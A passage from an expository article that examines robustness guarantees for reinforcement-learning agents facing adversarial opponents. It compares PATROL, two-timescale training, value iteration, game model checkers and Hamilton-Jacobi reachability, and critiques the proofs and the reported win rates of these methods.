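3. Train the policy against that opponent for a fixed number of PPO updates.
4. Update a network that estimates the expected reward of each pair, and return to step 2.
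5. After the last round, play all the policies against each other and keep the strongest one for each side.

The aim is to shrink a gap. For the k-th pair, with policies π_k and α_k, the gap is

E = max_j V(π_j, α_k) − min_j V(π_k, α_j),

where j runs over the population. The first term is the most that any first player in the population gets against α_k. The second is the least that π_k gets against any second player. The gap is never negative, and if the population contained every possible policy, a gap of zero would mean that the pair was an equilibrium.

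The theorem states that training with a suitably bounded learning rate converges to a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone, where ε is the error of the network that estimates rewards. Bounding this error requires at least (C/ε²)·log(2/p) training episodes, where C is a constant and p is the chance that the bound fails, so halving ε takes four times as many episodes.

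### Results in six games

Guo and colleagues compared PATROL with ordinary self-play in four MuJoCo games, Pong and StarCraft II. They set K to 2. The table gives the first player's win rate for three pairings, in the order of the equilibrium inequality.

| Game | Self-play's first player against PATROL's second | PATROL's first against PATROL's second | PATROL's first against self-play's second |
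|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 14% | 24% | 42% |
| Kick and Defend | 44% | 56% | 85% |
| Sumo Humans | 22% | 49% | 55% |
| Sumo Ants | 41% | 50% | 54% |
| Pong | 47% | 51% | 52% |
| StarCraft II | 26% | 52% | 76% |

At an equilibrium, the numbers in each row must rise from left to right, and they do in all six games. However, each row covers only one alternative policy per player, and the inequality has to hold for every alternative policy.

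The researchers then trained new attackers against the finished policies, using the methods of Gleave and colleagues and of Wu and colleagues. In every game, these attackers won less often on average than the opponent that PATROL had already trained. Attackers against self-play victims did better than those victims' original opponents. In Sumo Ants, the attackers did about equally well whichever method had trained the victim.

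The defence did not make the agents weaker against normal opponents. In the five games for which other researchers had released players, PATROL's policies lost to those players less often than self-play's did. In videos of the MuJoCo games, attackers trained against PATROL no longer behaved strangely. Attackers trained against self-play still did, but PATROL's agents ignored them. PATROL needed more computing time, and training in You Shall Not Pass took 41.5 hours instead of 24.

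### How much the theorem proves

The win rates show that PATROL is better than self-play, but they do not establish a guaranteed minimum. Any such guarantee depends on the theorem, which has several weaknesses.

First, convergence is only asymptotic. The theorem does not give a number of training rounds after which the policy is safe, so nobody can attach a guaranteed win rate to a particular trained agent.

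The proof also assumes a population large enough to contain the best response to the policies it converges to. With two policies per side, a gap of zero is a much weaker guarantee. If all four policies in a game of rock-paper-scissors choose rock, the gap is zero, even though paper would beat them all. Raising K from 2 to 3 improved the first player's win rate against self-play in You Shall Not Pass only from 42% to 44%. This small gain suggests diminishing returns but does not show that two policies include the best response.

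A step in the proof also seems to fail for the games that matter. To show that each update brings the policies closer to equilibrium, the proof uses an inequality that holds if the first player's reward is a concave function of its policy, which roughly means that it has a single peak. Guo and colleagues derive this inequality from another one about single updates, which does not imply it. If the reward has a low peak and a high one, a policy can improve with every update and still end up at the low peak, just as someone who always walks uphill can end up on the lower of two hills. The theorem is supposed to cover such rewards, but unless this step can be repaired, the proof covers only simpler ones. PATROL found the known equilibrium in all seven toy games, including two with difficult reward functions, so the method may work even where the proof does not apply.

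The published win rates contain another warning. Sumo Ants is a symmetric game, so an equilibrium policy should at least break even against any opponent. When PATROL's two ants play each other, the first wins 50% of games and the second 30%. If a draw counts as half a win, the second scores only 40%. Unless this is a chance result, the second ant's policy is not an equilibrium policy. (In Sumo Humans, the corresponding rates are 49% and 72%. They add up to more than 100%, so they cannot both be shares of the same set of games.)

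Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that the guarantee does not extend to turn-based games such as Go and poker, though they expect an adapted version to work there in practice. They add that the guaranteed reward depends on the game and may be low. PATROL's first player in You Shall Not Pass wins only 24% of games against its partner, so no guarantee for that policy can exceed 24%. If the pair is at equilibrium, no other policy for that side can guarantee more than 24% either, and a developer would do better to change the task than to retrain the agent.

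### A fast attacker and a slow victim

Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis that gives a general reason to doubt that a simple method can always find an equilibrium. The result concerns problems in which one side maximises a quantity and the other minimises it. If that quantity can depend on the two sides' choices in any way, it is computationally hard to find even a local equilibrium, where neither side can gain by making a small change. PATROL's theorem is consistent with this result because it does not guarantee convergence within any particular time, but a fast method has to exploit some special structure of the problem.

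Liu and colleagues found such a structure in Markov games with finitely many states and actions, when each player stores a separate probability for every action in every state. A player's payoff can still depend on its policy in complicated ways, but if no small change to the policy would help, no large change would either.

Their method trains the two sides at different speeds. In each round, the attacker finds its best response to the current victim, and the victim then makes one small improvement against that attacker. A version that needs less compute lets both make small improvements but gives the attacker a much higher learning rate, so it stays close to its best response. The victim therefore always trains against a nearly worst-case attacker instead of one that is about to change.

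In rock-paper-scissors, all four tested methods in which both sides learn at the same speed left the victim exploitable. The two players keep cycling through the moves, as in matching pennies. But when the attacker learns faster, a victim that plays rock slightly too often immediately faces paper, shifts a little towards scissors, and stays close to playing each move a third of the time.

They proved that the victim's worst-case reward, averaged over T rounds of training, comes within δ of the best achievable value. For the version with exact best responses, T is 1/δ² multiplied by a polynomial in the number of states, the numbers of actions, 1/(1 − γ) and the mismatch coefficient. Unlike PATROL's theorem, this one bounds the training time. Because the guarantee applies to the average over all the victims produced during training, the method outputs one of them at random instead of the last.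 In the cheaper version, the number of rounds in the proof grows as 1/δ¹⁰, so halving δ takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

The theorem assumes that the probabilities are stored in a table, which limits it to small games. In Go, each of the 361 points is empty, black or white, which allows up to 3³⁶¹, or about 10¹⁷², arrangements. No table can hold them, and replacing the table with a neural network may bring back the suboptimal local maxima. The bound also depends on the mismatch coefficient, which measures how much more often play visits a state than training episodes start there. If every episode starts from an empty board, the coefficient is infinite and the bound is useless.

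Experiments with Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker, supported the method. The game is so small that searching every line of play finds the exact best response, and hence the victim's exact exploitability. Training with exact best responses gave the lowest exploitability. The version that needs less computation came close if the attacker learned fast enough, and training at equal speeds did worse. The theorem does not strictly cover Kuhn poker, because players cannot see each other's cards, but the exact measurement is itself a guarantee for the trained policy.

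No such search is possible in RoboSumo, where the researchers used neural networks and trained new attackers with PPO against the finished victims. Attackers did worse against victims trained with the two speeds than against victims from self-play or from training at equal speeds, whether they controlled the opponent 100%, 70% or 30% of the time. These results are evidence of better resistance, but not a guarantee.

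### A bound for attackers with partial control

Liu and colleagues also give a bound that requires no retraining. If the attacker controls the opponent with probability ε_π at each step, the victim's expected total reward changes by at most

2ε_π / (1 − γ)².

This covers every policy the attacker might use.

The bound is very loose for long games. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the total discounted reward cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100, while the bound is 20,000·ε_π.

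| Chance of control at each step (ε_π) | Largest possible loss according to the bound |
|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 20 |
| 0.005 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 4,000 |

When ε_π is 0.005, meaning the attacker controls one step in 200, the bound already allows the victim to lose everything. The attackers in RoboSumo had at least 40 times as much control. Liu and colleagues note that the bound may be loose when γ is close to 1.

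A simple argument gives a tighter bound. Until the attacker first gets control, the attacked game is identical to a normal one, so only later rewards can differ. Adding up the discounted rewards that might be lost gives at most

ε_π / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε_π)].

At an ε_π of 0.005, this is 33 out of 100, which is still informative. At 0.2, it is 96. If an attacker has substantial control, neither bound can replace an analysis of what the attacker could do with that control.

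### Solving small games exactly

For a finite game with known rules, a computer can calculate the best guarantee directly. Shapley's method, called value iteration, starts by giving every state a value of zero. For each state, it then makes a table of the victim's payoff for each pair of actions, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. It solves the table as a small game, stores the result as the state's new value, and repeats the process for all states.

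Each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. With γ = 0.99, 459 passes are enough to make the error a hundred times smaller. The user therefore knows after each pass how far the result can be from the true value, a bound that PATROL's theorem does not provide.

Model checkers, programs that prove properties of systems by calculating over all their possible behaviours, use methods of this kind. A developer can use a model checker for games to prove that a drone will reach its target with a stated probability whatever other aircraft do. Such a proof normally assumes exact transition probabilities. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) replaces them with intervals. If flight data show only that a manoeuvre succeeds between 90% and 95% of the time, the calculation uses whichever probability in that range is worst for the protected player.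 Formally, it treats nature as an extra player on the opponent's side. The paper's implementation in the model checker PRISM-games took about as long to solve zero-sum games with intervals as games with exact probabilities.

These models have finitely many states and no neural networks. In *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*, Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022) add a network that converts a continuous environment into a finite number of readings. All points that produce the same reading form a region. Their algorithm divides the regions further where rewards or possible next states differ, until it can treat each region as a single state. Value iteration then works as in a finite game, and they prove that it converges to the true value.

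The example has two vehicles competing for two parking spots in a 4-by-4 square. A network assigns each position to one of 16 cells, and each vehicle can move in four directions or park. This is much simpler than controlling a simulated humanoid. The network only handles perception, and the algorithm calculates the decisions, so the method cannot certify an existing network that selects actions itself, as KataGo's does. The method also assumes that both players know the full state. *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (2023) addresses the case where they do not.

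### Treating the other agent as a worst-case disturbance

For robots, which move through continuous space, engineers have a separate method called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. It treats control as a game between the robot and a disturbance that is always as harmful as it can be. The disturbance can be wind or another agent whose speed and acceleration have known limits.

The method starts with a function that gives each state's distance to the nearest failure, such as a collision. The value of a state is the smallest distance over the period in question if the robot acts as well as possible and the disturbance is as harmful as possible. *MADR* (2025) states formally that a positive value means the robot can avoid failure under all admissible disturbances.

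Suppose a robot retreats along a corridor at up to 1 m/s from an agent that can move at up to 1.5 m/s, and a distance of less than 0.5 m counts as a collision. The agent can gain at most 0.5 m every second. If they start d metres apart, the value over T seconds is

d − 0.5 − 0.5T.

Over four seconds, the robot is safe if it starts more than 2.5 m from the agent. This holds however the agent moves within its speed limit, even if it hesitates or pretends to turn back. A per-step certificate can't give this result because it doesn't account for the agent's total movement across steps.

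In larger problems, a computer calculates the values on a grid covering all the states. *From Space to Time* (2025) describes this method as effective for systems with few dimensions. With 100 grid points per dimension, four dimensions require 100 million points and ten require 10²⁰. The networks that PATROL trained for You Shall Not Pass take 380 numbers as input.

Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate the values. *MADR* uses simulated runs of both players to guide the training. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) attempts to connect reachability with reinforcement learning, which can handle larger systems, while preserving what the values mean.

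The approximations no longer provide an absolute guarantee. In *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026), a simulated quadrotor with a ten-dimensional state flew between spherical obstacles, a problem too large for an exact grid. With the new method's learned safe regions, it collided in 0.004% to 0.16% of runs, depending on the room. Two competing methods had collision rates of 0.05% to 0.60% and 0.10% to 13.2%. The best of these rates may be good enough for many purposes, but the obstacles were not opponents, and rare errors matter more when an opponent can learn to cause them.

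### What a trained attacker can prove

When exact calculation is impossible, developers test agents against trained attackers, but a single test can be misleading. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026), two pursuers try to catch an evader on a square field with an obstacle in the middle, a game whose state has ten dimensions. The trained evader escaped in all 50 trials against pursuers that used a standard planning method, but was caught in 42% of trials against pursuers trained with the paper's own method.

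For any attacker α′,

min over α of V(π, α) ≤ V(π, α′).

The attacker's result is therefore an upper limit on the reward that the victim can guarantee. The first test set the limit on the evader's guaranteed escape rate at 100%, which rules nothing out. The second lowered it to about 58%. A better pair of pursuers might lower it further, but no test can raise it.

More games against the same pursuers do not show how the evader would fare against different ones. If the evader escapes in all 50 trials, a statistician can be 95% confident that these pursuers would catch it less than about 6% of the time. That bound does not apply to other pursuers, because games against them are not drawn from the same distribution as the trials.

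The attacks on PATROL and on the defended RoboSumo victims must be read the same way. Guo and colleagues treat the failure of new attackers to beat PATROL's own opponents as confirmation of a guaranteed minimum, but the attack method might also explain that failure. In the experiments with defended Go programs, some attackers stopped improving, while others found a working strategy after a long period without progress.

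Failed attacks are still useful evidence if the attackers were strong. They are stronger evidence if the same method, with the same computing power, has beaten similar victims, or if several different methods have all failed. A guarantee, however, requires a proof that limits the victim's losses whatever strategy the opponent uses. If a proof guaranteed a win rate of at least 30% and the best known attacker held the victim to 35%, the victim's true worst-case win rate would be between 30% and 35%.

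### When an attacker can also falsify observations

An opponent guarantee assumes accurate sensors. Liu and colleagues use air traffic control as an example of a system in which this is often reasonable. To falsify a radar reading, an attacker might have to manipulate the sensor or break into the communication system, while flying a drone nearby is much easier. But a well-equipped attacker could do both, and sensors also make errors when nobody attacks them. A developer who worries about both needs

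J(π, α, δ) ≥ c for every opponent α and every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Observation-norm certificates can supply the second half of this guarantee. Kumar and colleagues estimated p, the noisy agent's chance of success without perturbations, against one opponent. If someone proved that p is at least 80% against every opponent, the formula would apply to all of them, and it would guarantee at least a 44% chance of success under a perturbation budget of one standard deviation of the noise. The proof would have to cover the noisy agent, since noise may make a policy easier or harder to exploit.

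If per-step certificates hold in every state an opponent can bring about, the victim keeps the whole opponent guarantee. Meeting this condition is rarely possible for robots that react to their opponents, but it is easier in board games because their positions are discrete.

The unbeatable noughts-and-crosses program from the invented example has no certificate at any radius. Suppose it first rounds each input to the nearest whole number. Rounding removes any perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm below 0.5, so the program is safe against every legal opponent and every such perturbation at once.

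The same rounding step would work for a version of KataGo whose inputs are all 0 or 1. Every move in every position would be certified for any ℓ∞ radius below 0.5, which is more than 100 times the radius in the Atari experiments. But rounding does not change unperturbed inputs, so the cyclic attacker would win exactly as often as before.
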